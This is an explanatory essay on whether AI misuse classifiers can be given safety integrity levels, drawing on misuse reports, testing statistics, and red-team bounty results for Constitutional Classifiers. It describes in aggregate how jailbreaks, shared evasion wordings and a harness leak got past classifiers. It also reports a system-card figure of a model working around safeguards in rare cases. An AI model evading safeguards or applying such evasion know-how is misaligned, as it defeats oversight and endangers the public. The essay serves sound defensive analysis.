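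Copying a model by distillation needs a third calculation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which used them to train its own models. Those exchanges formed one campaign, averaging about 68,000 requests an hour. The formula for at least one success does not apply here because one answer contributes almost nothing to training a new model. If a classifier missed 1% of that traffic, the copier would still collect 1.5 million exchanges. The developer has to estimate how many exchanges make a useful copy and treat the campaign as successful once the copier has collected more than that.

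Campaigns are hard to count because logs record individual requests, and somebody has to investigate to work out which requests belong to the same campaign. Accounts are a poor substitute because they don't match campaigns one to one. Anthropic found one account that was passing on messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers. It also found nine accounts belonging to a Russian group developing a drone swarm, and the group used eight of them only for ordinary work.

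### What developers publish about misuse

Developers publish a lot about misuse, but little of it can be used as a demand rate. The table uses Anthropic's transparency reports of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
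| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in the last half-year, but this does not show a similar rise in dangerous requests. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or for using its products from countries it does not serve. Distillers create accounts in bulk, and Alibaba had one pool of nearly 5,000. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%, so mistaken bans may account for some of the increase in bans.

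The July report has a better figure for one narrow hazard. Anthropic compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, and in the first half of 2026 this led to 12,614 reports to the US clearing house for such material, or about 70 a day. This figure is close to a demand rate because the event is precisely defined and matches are rarely wrong, but it leaves out images that nobody has catalogued.

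For cyberattacks, Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because they were detailed enough to match the activity with a public catalogue of attack techniques. They recorded 13,873 observations, about 17 for each account. The sample can't be used to estimate a total, but it shows how much the frequency of demands depends on the hazardous event. Malware development appeared in 560 accounts, while movement from one computer to another inside a victim's network appeared in only 54. A guardrail specified for such movement would face about a tenth as many demands from these accounts as one specified for malware development.

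Anthropic's threat report describes a search through 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions. The search found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These were the efforts under way in that month, and the number that start each year depends on how long they last. About 32 start annually if each lasts a year, and about 210 if each lasts a month. Only the minority with dangerous uses would count as demands, and Anthropic does not give their number.

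OpenAI's threat reports mostly consist of case studies rather than totals. For instance, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of banned ChatGPT accounts. Adding up different companies' cases would not produce a total either, because one operation may use several models at different stages, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes. Each company therefore sees part of the operation, and a sum would count it more than once.

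System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, sometimes report how often the model itself behaves in a certain way. For example, Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards, or did something similar, in under 0.01% of cases. If customers' tasks resembled those of Anthropic's employees, a service with a million responses a day would see fewer than 100 such cases a day.

### Why a flag rate is not a demand rate

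A developer always knows how often its classifier blocks something, and it is tempting to use that number. But the blocks are a mixture:

blocks = hazardous exchanges caught + harmless exchanges blocked

The count of flags leaves out missed attacks, and it can include far more harmless queries than attacks. It also depends heavily on the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 paper on a classifier system for Claude, reports that the system flagged 0.05% of queries in a trial on real traffic in December 2025, against 0.38% for an earlier system. On ten million queries, that is 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. The traffic may have differed, but the new system was also built to have few false alarms. Its 5,000 flags could consist of 100 attacks and 4,900 harmless queries, or of 4,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless queries.

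Sometimes the developer raises the number of blocked requests on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so that it could release the model for other work. It also gave the classifiers a larger "safety margin" than on earlier models, so they block some requests known to be harmless or low-risk. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes the company as saying the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic later cut the biology blocks by about 85%, without a matching fall in the number of people looking for pathogens.

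Counting conversations about a dangerous subject also overcounts demands. OpenAI has said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. At three to one, three quarters of the scam-related conversations would not be demands.

To measure the demand rate properly, a developer would have to take a random sample of all traffic, including exchanges that the classifier allowed, and have experts judge it. If one exchange in 100,000 is hazardous, finding 100 of them takes a sample of about ten million. A developer can reduce the work by sampling suspicious traffic more heavily and correcting for this, but the estimate will still leave out attacks that look innocent to the experts.

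### What changes the demand rate

For a classifier that reads the model's answers, the demand rate has three factors:

demands = requests for dangerous help × share the model would answer × share of those answers that would really help

If 1,000 such requests arrive each day, the model answers 5% of them, and 20% of those answers give real help, the classifier receives ten demands a day.

Refusal training lowers the second factor. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, classes this training separately from classifiers and access controls, and suggests that a model with stronger refusal training might need fewer access restrictions. In the formula, a lower second factor would make up for a higher first one. But refusals can also raise the first factor, because a person who is refused may rephrase the request and try again. A classifier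 that reads requests before the model answers will flag many that the model would have refused anyway, so those flags prevent nothing.

Account bans affect the first factor, and for campaigns they limit the number of attempts. If a ban ended each of the 20 invented campaigns after 50 attempts instead of 500, the chance of success would fall from 39% to 4.9%. But an operator who opened nine more accounts in turn would be back at 500 attempts and 39%. Anthropic's report shows that operators do return after bans. In May 2026 the company banned a platform that sold access to Anthropic's models to virologists in countries Anthropic does not serve, and the operator was back within days. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool.

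Strong protection on one model can also push demands towards another, because users, unlike overpressure in a vessel, can look for a weaker target. Zhipu, a Chinese AI lab, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Demands on the best-protected model fall in such cases, but the developer should calculate the risk for all its models together.

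A rise in capability mainly increases the third factor, the share of answers that give real help. Anthropic judged that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, and says it can no longer give that assurance for its current ones. The same request from the same user may have needed no blocking in 2025 but be a demand now. If the share rises from 20% to 80%, the ten demands a day become 40.

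More capable models may also attract more ambitious users. Guru and colleagues scored each banned account for risk, partly by how much the model had contributed to the harm. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They say better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more people, including some with little skill, using the models inside networks after breaking in.

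## Whether a guardrail can be given a safety integrity level

Suppose a classifier lets through one hazardous request in 200 during its developer's tests. That miss rate, 0.005, is in the range for safety integrity level (SIL) 2 in the low-demand table, so the developer might want to advertise a "SIL 2 guardrail". To justify the claim, the developer would need a reason for choosing 0.005 as the target, tests that demonstrate it, and evidence that the guardrail meets the other conditions for a SIL.

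### Setting a target

Choosing a target takes a demand rate and a tolerable frequency. The invented service from the previous section faces 20 serious campaigns a year. If its developer decides to tolerate one successful campaign in ten years, then

0.1 per year = 20 per year × PFD

and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) must be 0.005 or lower for each campaign. If a campaign makes 500 independent attempts, the classifier may miss only about one attempt in 100,000. A classifier that misses one attempt in 200 is 500 times too weak for this target, although the figure 0.005 appears in both calculations.

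The two columns of the SIL table give different results for this target. A PFD of 0.005 is SIL 2, but 0.1 successful campaigns a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, slightly too high even for SIL 1. The target is clearer when stated as a miss rate per campaign, without a SIL.

Few AI companies have published the tolerable frequency that this calculation starts from. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and almost all the companies failed to define a quantitative risk tolerance. A target needs a limit on how often a harm may happen as well as a measure of its severity, and some frameworks put numbers on severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines severe harm as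 thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

One of the twelve companies, xAI, did set a number for its safeguards. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries before release. If that rate were treated as a PFD, it would fall within SIL 1. However, the model's own refusals also lower the rate, so the limit applies to the model and its guardrails together. The limit is also per query. At one answer in 20, someone who made 500 independent attempts would almost certainly get at least one answer.

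### How many tests a target needs

If a classifier misses each hazardous request with probability p, the probability that it passes n independent tests without a miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, (1 − p)^n is about 0.049, so a classifier that misses 1% or more of hazardous requests would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time. A developer that sees no misses in 300 tests can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.01. For any other target miss rate p, the same confidence requires about 3/p tests with no misses, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

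The table applies this to the upper limit of each SIL for low demand. The last column assumes that one exchange in 100,000 is hazardous and that the developer finds its test cases by sampling real traffic.

| SIL | PFD must be below | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss | Exchanges to sample for the tests with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 30 | 47 | 3 million |
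| 2 | 0.01 | 300 | 470 | 30 million |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 300 million |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 3 billion |

The developer has to decide before testing how many misses it will allow. If it keeps adding tests until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

A classifier also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. One with a true miss rate of 0.005 meets a target of 0.01, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 tests without a miss. At a true miss rate of 0.001, the chance is 74%.

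Showing that the guardrail meets the target of 0.005 per campaign would take 600 staged campaigns with no successful attack. At one week per campaign, a single team of testers would need about 12 years. If attempts were independent, 300,000 single requests would give the same confidence, and a classifier can process that many quickly. But testing with single requests cannot show how well the classifier holds up against someone who learns from each refusal.

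Targets for failures per hour can require even more tests. The other invented service, with 1,000 hazardous requests a day, would have to miss fewer than one in about 4.2 million to get below the ceiling for SIL 1. Showing that would take about 12.5 million hazardous test requests without a miss. If an expert spent one minute checking that each request was hazardous, the checking alone would take about 100 working years.

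### What the tests assume

The rule of 3/p depends on several assumptions, and each can fail for a classifier:

| Assumption | How it can fail | What 300 tests without a miss then show |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are a random sample of the hazardous requests the classifier will face | The developer writes plain requests, while real users disguise theirs | The miss rate on plain requests only |
| The tests are independent | The 300 tests are 100 requests, each in three wordings | In the worst case, a miss rate below 0.03 instead of 0.01 |
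| Reviewers notice every miss | They overlook half of the misses | A miss rate below 0.02 |
| The classifier stays the same | The developer retrains it after the tests | Nothing certain about the new version |
| The tests cover the whole safety function | The testers send requests straight to the classifier | Nothing about the software that withholds the answer |

The first assumption can have the largest effect. Suppose a classifier misses 0.1% of plain requests and 10% of disguised ones. If 1% of the test requests are disguised, it misses about 0.2% on average and has a 55% chance of catching all 300 test requests. If half of the hazardous requests in real use are disguised, it misses about 5% of them. The developer could therefore have good test evidence that the guardrail meets a target of 0.01 when its miss rate in use is about five times that.

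Engineers can avoid this problem for some learned systems by testing across the full range of conditions. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes NASA's experiments with an F-15 fighter that used a neural network to help the pilot keep control when parts of the wing or tail were not working. To check such controllers, engineers ran large numbers of random simulations across the aircraft's possible states. An aircraft's state consists of measurable quantities with known ranges, such as speed, height and angle, but no equivalent list covers everything a person might type.

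Sampling last month's traffic helps with plain requests and common disguises, but it cannot cover the disguises people will invent next month, especially those invented to replace ones the classifier stopped.

### The limits of statistical testing

Even when every assumption holds, a clean test record supports only a modest prediction. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running equally long again without failing. This holds for an observer who starts with no particular belief about the program's reliability. If that observer initially treats every miss rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n tests without a miss, the probability that the next m also pass is

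(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 300 clean tests, the classifier has a 91% chance of stopping all of the next 30 hazardous requests and a 50% chance of stopping all of the next 300. A service with 1,000 such requests a day would receive 300 in about seven hours.

Other evidence, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof, could make an observer more confident. Littlewood and Strigini argue that for very demanding targets, nearly all the confidence would have to come from this other evidence, and that it is rarely strong enough.

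Butler and Finelli (1993) came to a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 340 years for 1,000 copies running in parallel. They found that methods that extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix faults also need too much testing.

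The draft third edition of IEC 61508 gives the same figure, 10⁻⁹, as the lowest failure rate per hour that designers may claim for a single safety-related system. For low demand, the limit is a PFD of 10⁻⁵. According to the draft, these limits represent what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

Time is less of an obstacle for a classifier than for aircraft software. A flight control system has to run for an hour to produce an hour of evidence, but a classifier can judge thousands of texts in that hour. Realistic hazardous requests, however, are in short supply. A developer could use another language model to write 12.5 million of them, but the tests would then measure how well the classifier recognises that model's writing.

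Despite these limits, a developer can realistically run 300 or even 3,000 carefully chosen tests, which is enough to demonstrate a miss rate below 1% or 0.1%, respectively, for a stated kind of request. A guardrail can therefore have a numerical target and statistical evidence for it, provided that the target is modest and the developer describes the requests used in the tests.

### What a SIL requires besides a failure rate

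Test results alone would not make the guardrail SIL 2. All software failures are systematic, and according to IEC's draft, engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of such failures. The draft still allows them to claim that a safety function meets its target if they have met all the requirements, including those on how to develop the software. For conventional safety software, engineers therefore usually infer the number in the SIL table from the development methods rather than measure it.

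IEC 61508 calls the result of these methods systematic capability. It has four grades, SC 1 to SC 4, which correspond to the four SILs. IEC's draft of Part 3, which covers software, describes it as "a measure of confidence" that a system meets its safety requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults. A higher grade requires more rigorous methods.

Several stages of development have no good equivalent for a learned classifier:

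| Development stage | Conventional safety software | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Engineers write down each required behaviour | A written policy and labelled examples, which cover only some cases |
| Detailed design and coding | A reviewer can ask why each line of code is there | Training sets the parameters, and nobody can give a reason for each one |
| Static analysis, which checks a program without running it | Tools find errors such as a value that the program never sets | The tools can check the code that runs the network but not what the network has learned |
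| Module testing | Engineers test each part against its own specification | The network's layers have no separate specifications |
| Modification | Engineers work out which parts a change affects and retest them | Retraining can change the response to any input, so the developer has to retest everything |

A developer might object that a measured miss rate is better evidence than a list of methods. The objection has some merit, because IEC's draft bases its requirements for systematic faults on "experience and judgement", and nobody has shown that following the methods for SC 2 produces a PFD below 0.01. Passing 300 well-chosen tests provides direct evidence of how well a classifier performs, and much conventional software lacks such evidence.

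But good development methods also reduce faults in situations that no test covered. If the logic unit for a pressure vessel has a specification and readable code, a reviewer can see that it will close the valve at every pressure above the limit. Testing a learned classifier on 300 requests does not establish how it will respond to a new kind of request. Ladkin writes that IEC 61508's techniques do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse. He considers statistical techniques possible in theory but controversial for safety-related software. A classifier built on a language model is a black box in the same sense, although Ladkin was not writing about language models.

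The advertisement is also wrong because IEC's draft does not allow a final SIL for only part of a safety function. The SIL applies to the whole chain, which for a guardrail includes the classifier, the threshold, the software that withholds the answer and the servers they run on. If the withholding software had a systematic capability of SC 3 and the classifier had none, the chain would not qualify for any SIL.

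According to a note in the draft, a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs any AI software. A manufacturer could therefore sell a chip suitable for SIL 3 functions, and a developer could run a classifier on it. The rating would mean that the chip is unlikely to corrupt the classifier's calculations, but it would not show that the classifier recognises nerve agents.

### Technology classes in TR 5469

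TR 5469 deals with black-box software through its three technology classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and engineers cannot identify additional methods that fill the gap.

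The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives no set of requirements for Class III at usage levels A1 to C, because nobody knew of adequate methods when ISO and IEC published the report in 2024. A classifier that blocks answers automatically falls in this range, at Level A1. The class does not matter at Level D, but the classifier cannot qualify for it because it is part of the safety function.

A single product can contain more than one class. The libraries that multiply a neural network's numbers are ordinary software, which engineers can review as Class I, but according to the Indian text, the deep learning model that uses them is more likely to be Class II or III. A simple machine learning model can also be Class I if engineers can analyse and verify what it has learned, because they can then treat the result as ordinary engineering knowledge. A formula with three learned weights might qualify,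 but a language model with billions of parameters would not.

To decide between Class II and Class III, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and processing inputs to produce outputs. Engineers choose the properties they want at each stage, look for methods that achieve them, and set criteria for accepting the results. For a classifier that blocks production methods for a fixed list of chemicals, they might choose these:

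| Stage | Desired property | Is there a method for showing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring data | The examples cover every chemical on the list in every language the service supports | Yes, people can check the examples against the list |
| Learning | Rewording a request does not change the verdict | Partly. Tests can cover ordinary rewording, but not every wording an attacker could find |
| Processing | The service withholds every answer that scores above the threshold | Yes, the methods for ordinary software |

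The class depends on the answer for the learning stage. Hospital staff might mistype a drug's name or describe it in an unusual way, but they are not looking for words that defeat the classifier. A developer could therefore test the classifier on a realistic sample of their requests. If the hospital needed only a modest risk reduction, a classifier for dosing questions could reasonably count as Class II.

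A classifier that has to stop weapons-related answers on a public service is Class III, because its hazardous event has no exact specification and its most important demands come from people who search for its weaknesses. Developers have additional methods, such as paying people to attack the classifier, but these find individual weaknesses and do not show how many remain. The class depends on what methods engineers know, so the same classifier might move to Class II if researchers found a way to put a reliable limit on the remaining weaknesses.

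Whatever the class, TR 5469 allows a classifier in this position to be trained only during development at Levels A to C. A developer can collect attacks from live traffic, retrain the classifier offline and release a tested new version, but a classifier that kept adjusting its own parameters in service would be outside the scheme. According to the Indian text, this is because continuous improvement moves a system's behaviour away from what engineers tested.

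Ladkin makes a more basic criticism of TR 5469, arguing that it describes AI as a store of knowledge that conventional software consults for an answer, such as a prediction. That description does not fit a neural network that directly steers an aircraft, because the network outputs commands and receives the results through its sensors. It fits a classifier well, since other software requests a classification and acts on it. The criticism applies more to a guardrail that takes over from an agent and chooses its next actions.

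### The third edition of IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has no such classes, but the third edition adds them to the standard. The draft of Part 1 that IEC circulated in February 2025 applies to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The clause that says this does not mention Class III. Under this wording, a developer could seek a SIL for a function that contained a Class II classifier, but not for one that contained a Class III classifier.

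The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. Afterwards, IEC still listed the third edition as in development and the 2010 edition as the published one. Voting on Part 7 closed the same day. That part includes a revised annex on "proven in use" software, which engineers accept because of its operating record. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition.

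IEC's summary of the final version still lists a clarification about AI and software technology classes among the changes. It omits the draft's sentence about Class II, so that rule needs to be checked against the published text. According to the summary, the only new requirements related to AI, human factors and security concern the hazard and risk analysis. The standard refers to outside guidance for everything else on these subjects.

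That guidance is not ready for AI. Part 1 of TS 22440 is meant to contain the requirements, including those for AI within a safety function and for conventional safety functions around an AI system. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. The safety equipment certifier exida says the work is taking longer than expected. It also says the proposed methods may be unsuitable and the crucial ones may not have been discovered yet. The third edition may therefore appear before developers can use its route for Class II.

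The new edition will also offer limited help against attackers. The draft requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis, but it leaves the precautions against them to security standards. Attacks are an unusual extra cause of danger for a plant, but for a classifier that guards against weapons development, they are the demands that the safety function exists to meet.

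Other industries are also cautious. TR 5469 notes that some functional safety standards forbid AI. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a draft rail amendment that would acknowledge the potential of machine learning in areas not critical to safety, and give examples.

### Integrity levels designed for AI

Some safety engineers have proposed new levels instead of adapting the existing ones. Diemert, Millet and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, start from the SIL that an ordinary risk analysis assigns to a function. They then assess the complexity of the AI's task from the variety of its inputs (input entropy) and how loosely the input determines the output (output non-determinism). They combine this complexity with the SIL to get an "AI-SIL", which a team can use to choose development and checking methods.

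This separates the difficulty of a component's task from the amount of harm that depends on it, which a SIL alone would mix. An AI component that reads a single temperature and one that reads arbitrary text might both belong to SIL 2 functions, because the same amount of harm depends on each. The one that reads text has a much harder task and should need stronger evidence. A chat classifier would score very high on input entropy, since people can type anything, and lower on output entropy, since it only blocks or allows.

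An AI-SIL grades how much rigour a project needs but does not supply the methods for achieving it. If a weapons classifier is Class III, a high AI-SIL requires its developer to apply stricter methods that nobody has yet found. The similar name could also mislead customers, who might take "AI-SIL 2" as a promise of at most one failure in 100 demands.

### Credit without a SIL

A guardrail can reduce risk without having a SIL. Process engineers, for example, credit ordinary process control with a risk reduction factor of at most ten. IEC's draft does not cover a system that by itself can make the risk tolerable with less than SIL 1 performance.

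In the earlier example with refusal training, the classifier's 1% miss rate reduced 500 dangerous answers a year to five. If the classifier were credited with only a tenfold reduction, the developer would have to plan for 50. If that were too many, the developer would need another safeguard or a less dangerous model, because a better score on the same tests would not increase the credited reduction.

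The factor of ten comes from experience with control loops, and nobody has established that it suits classifiers. It is probably too pessimistic for plain requests, because a few hundred good tests can support a lower miss rate, but it may be too generous for determined attackers. Customers would therefore learn more from a separate miss rate for each kind of request than from a SIL. A developer could publish these rates with the number of tests, the version tested and how it chose the cases.

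## Attackers who adapt, and measuring protection by effort

The pressure in a vessel rises for the same few reasons every year, and none of them depends on how the shutdown valve works, so engineers can use past demands on the valve to predict future ones. But a person who wants a dangerous answer from a chatbot tries different requests until one gets past the classifier. That person then reuses the request and may share it with others, so each failure of the classifier changes the later demands on it.

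This matters because a miss rate is an average over many kinds of request:

miss rate = sum over all kinds of (share of demands of that kind × probability of missing that kind)

In a plant, the equipment and its surroundings determine how often each kind of hazardous situation arises, but attackers on a chatbot choose which hazardous requests to send. Suppose one hazardous request in 10,000 has a particular wording, and a classifier misses those requests but catches all others. Its miss rate is 0.01%. Once an attacker notices that the wording works, they will use it in every hazardous request, and the same classifier's miss rate for that attacker will be 100%.

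In the earlier example with 20 campaigns a year and 500 attempts in each, a miss rate of 0.01% led to about one successful campaign a year. That calculation assumed independent attempts, but if the first successful group posts its wording online, every later campaign can succeed on its first attempt. The yearly total then depends mostly on how soon the developer finds out and blocks the wording.

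### How safety engineering treats malice

Beyond the hazard analysis, IEC 61508 leaves malicious acts to security standards. IEC refers readers to the IEC 62443 series, which covers the security of industrial control systems, and to the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security. IEC TR 63069 gives guidance on coordinating safety and security.

IEC 62443 defines its four security levels by the kind of attacker rather than by a failure rate. The last column of the table is only an analogy, because the standard does not cover chatbots.

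| Security level | What the system must withstand | Possible equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violations | A student who strays into a forbidden topic |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | Someone who copies a published jailbreak |
| SL 3 | Attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation | Someone experienced at defeating classifiers who works on one for weeks |
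| SL 4 | As SL 3, but with extended resources and high motivation | A state organisation with its own staff and tools |

Engineers choose a target security level for each zone of a plant and compare it with the level the installed equipment achieves. They don't have to estimate how often attacks will come, which nobody can do well, but they also can't multiply a security level by a demand rate to get an accident frequency.

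Attacking a chatbot takes two separate skills, one with language models and one in the dangerous subject itself. Anthropic distinguishes them in a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it published in the summer of 2026. The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including whether it helps experts or only novices
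- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill with language models it takes to use
- how easily an attacker can find or obtain it

A CJS score grades a weakness that somebody has already found, whereas engineers choose a security level in advance. The score also changes with the tools available elsewhere. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it scores zero now that every scanner detects it.

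Nuclear regulators also describe the attacker in advance. A design basis threat specifies the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their number, their weapons and whether an employee is helping them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend design basis events for AI, and they treat design basis threats as an extension of that idea to security. They say that engineers often achieve resilience to threats within the design basis, but that resilience to threats beyond it is much harder. Threats beyond it include those that designers dismissed as incredible and those that nobody imagined. They also note that some losses, such as the loss of secret information, are permanent. Giving an attacker a weapons method is similar, because blocking the jailbreak afterwards does not take the method back.

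### An attack on the protection itself

In 2017, attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers, which did the same job as the logic unit in the vessel example. The attackers tried to install malicious software, now known as Triton, that would have let them change what the controllers did. Something went wrong, and some controllers moved to their safe state and shut the process down. Investigators found the intrusion when they looked into the shutdown.

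If the attack had worked, the attackers could have disabled the protection and then caused the dangerous condition themselves. The vessel calculation multiplies a demand rate by a probability of failure on demand (PFD) because the outlet valve and the shutdown function fail for separate reasons and rarely at the same time. An attacker who controls both can make them fail together, which a PFD calculated from wear and breakdowns doesn't account for.

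Attacks like Triton are rare in industry, but every jailbreak of a chatbot works in a similar way. The attacker uses one message both to request the dangerous answer, which is the demand, and to try to get past the classifier, which is the attack on the protection.

### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented defences against jailbreaks. They are named after a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The classifiers are trained on many example requests and answers that a language model writes using this list. In the first design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), one classifier checks the request and another checks the answer as the model writes it.

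Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. They had to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that a helpful-only model gave. Nobody succeeded with all ten. The best participant got six answers as detailed as the helpful-only model's.

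One report looked like a complete success at first, but the fault was in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more word fragments after the classifier had flagged the answer. In the vessel analogy, the sensor and logic unit worked but the valve closed late.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a commercial product. The 0.38% refusal rate used for comparison in later work comes from an improved version. This figure is the increase in refusals across a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Sharma and colleagues tested the improved version only with automated attacks. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The 2025 evidence that people could not break the classifiers therefore comes from a different system than the evidence that customers could tolerate them.

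*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) reports both kinds of evidence for each of four systems. It defines a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that obtained answers to more than five of the testers' eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | How it works | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
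|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | Separate classifiers read the request and the answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads the answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | A cheap classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | A very cheap check of the model's internal activity passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0050 | 0.050% |

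The final system also needed only 3.5% as much computation as the older design. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Four attacks on the older design got all eight answers, after an average of 27 hours' work each, and one attack on the exchange classifier did so after 100 hours.

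These results favour the newer designs, but the counts are small. If the final system had been as weak as the older design, there would still have been about a 12% chance of testers finding no more than one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. The rules also changed between tests. For the last two systems, testers had sample questions, free access and a maximum reward of $35,000. Better information and rewards should lead to more discoveries, but free access may encourage people to send more queries, which would lower the number of discoveries per query.

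### Why a discovery rate is not a PFD

Four attacks got past the older design on every question. Yet its rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, about 0.00002, would be in the range for SIL 4 if it were a PFD. The final system's figure of 0.000005 would be lower than the smallest PFD that IEC's draft allows designers to claim.

A PFD is the share of demands on which the protection fails, while the discovery rate is the number of different weaknesses found per query. Most of those queries are unsuccessful steps in a search. If a tester finds a jailbreak on query 50,000 and then uses it to get 1,000 dangerous answers, the classifier has failed 1,000 times, but the count of weaknesses rises by only one. A careless tester who needs twice as many queries to find the same weaknesses also halves the discovery rate, though the classifier is no better.

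Treating each participant's attempts as one campaign gives a figure closer to a PFD. The 183 people who attacked the 2025 prototype spent an average of 26 hours each, and none found a universal jailbreak. By the rule for tests without a miss, this would put the success rate of such campaigns below about 1.6% with 95% confidence, which is in the SIL 1 range. But the figure applies only to attackers like these participants, working for about as long and without learning from one another's successes, and only to a prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

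### From evasion effort to a risk estimate

Safes have ratings based on the effort needed to break into them. A common American rating, TL-30, means that skilled testers with ordinary tools could not get in within 30 minutes of working time. The owner can use the rating to decide how quickly a guard must respond to an alarm, even though it doesn't give the probability of a burglary.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures AI safeguards in a similar way and then converts the effort into risk. Its hypothetical developer has a model that could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer assumes the attackers are novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. This assumption is like a design basis threat. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

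The developer then goes through these steps:

1. Experts write a set of requests that represents the help a novice would need.
2. Red-teamers, people who attack the safeguards on the developer's behalf, try to obtain the answers. The developer records how many answers each person gets as the hours pass.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Red-teamers learn when they would have lost an account, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new one.
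4. Experts estimate how long novices would keep trying, and how likely they would be to succeed after a given time without the model or with an unprotected version.
5. The developer adds the time spent evading safeguards and calculates the risk from the protected model.
6. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model and compares the difference, called uplift, with a threshold chosen in advance.

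The central formula is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long novices persist, and p(t) is the probability that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. Safeguards enter the formula only through p. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day, so that r requests to the unprotected model take r/Q days, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days. Then

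p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

A novice with the protected model reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some give up before then.

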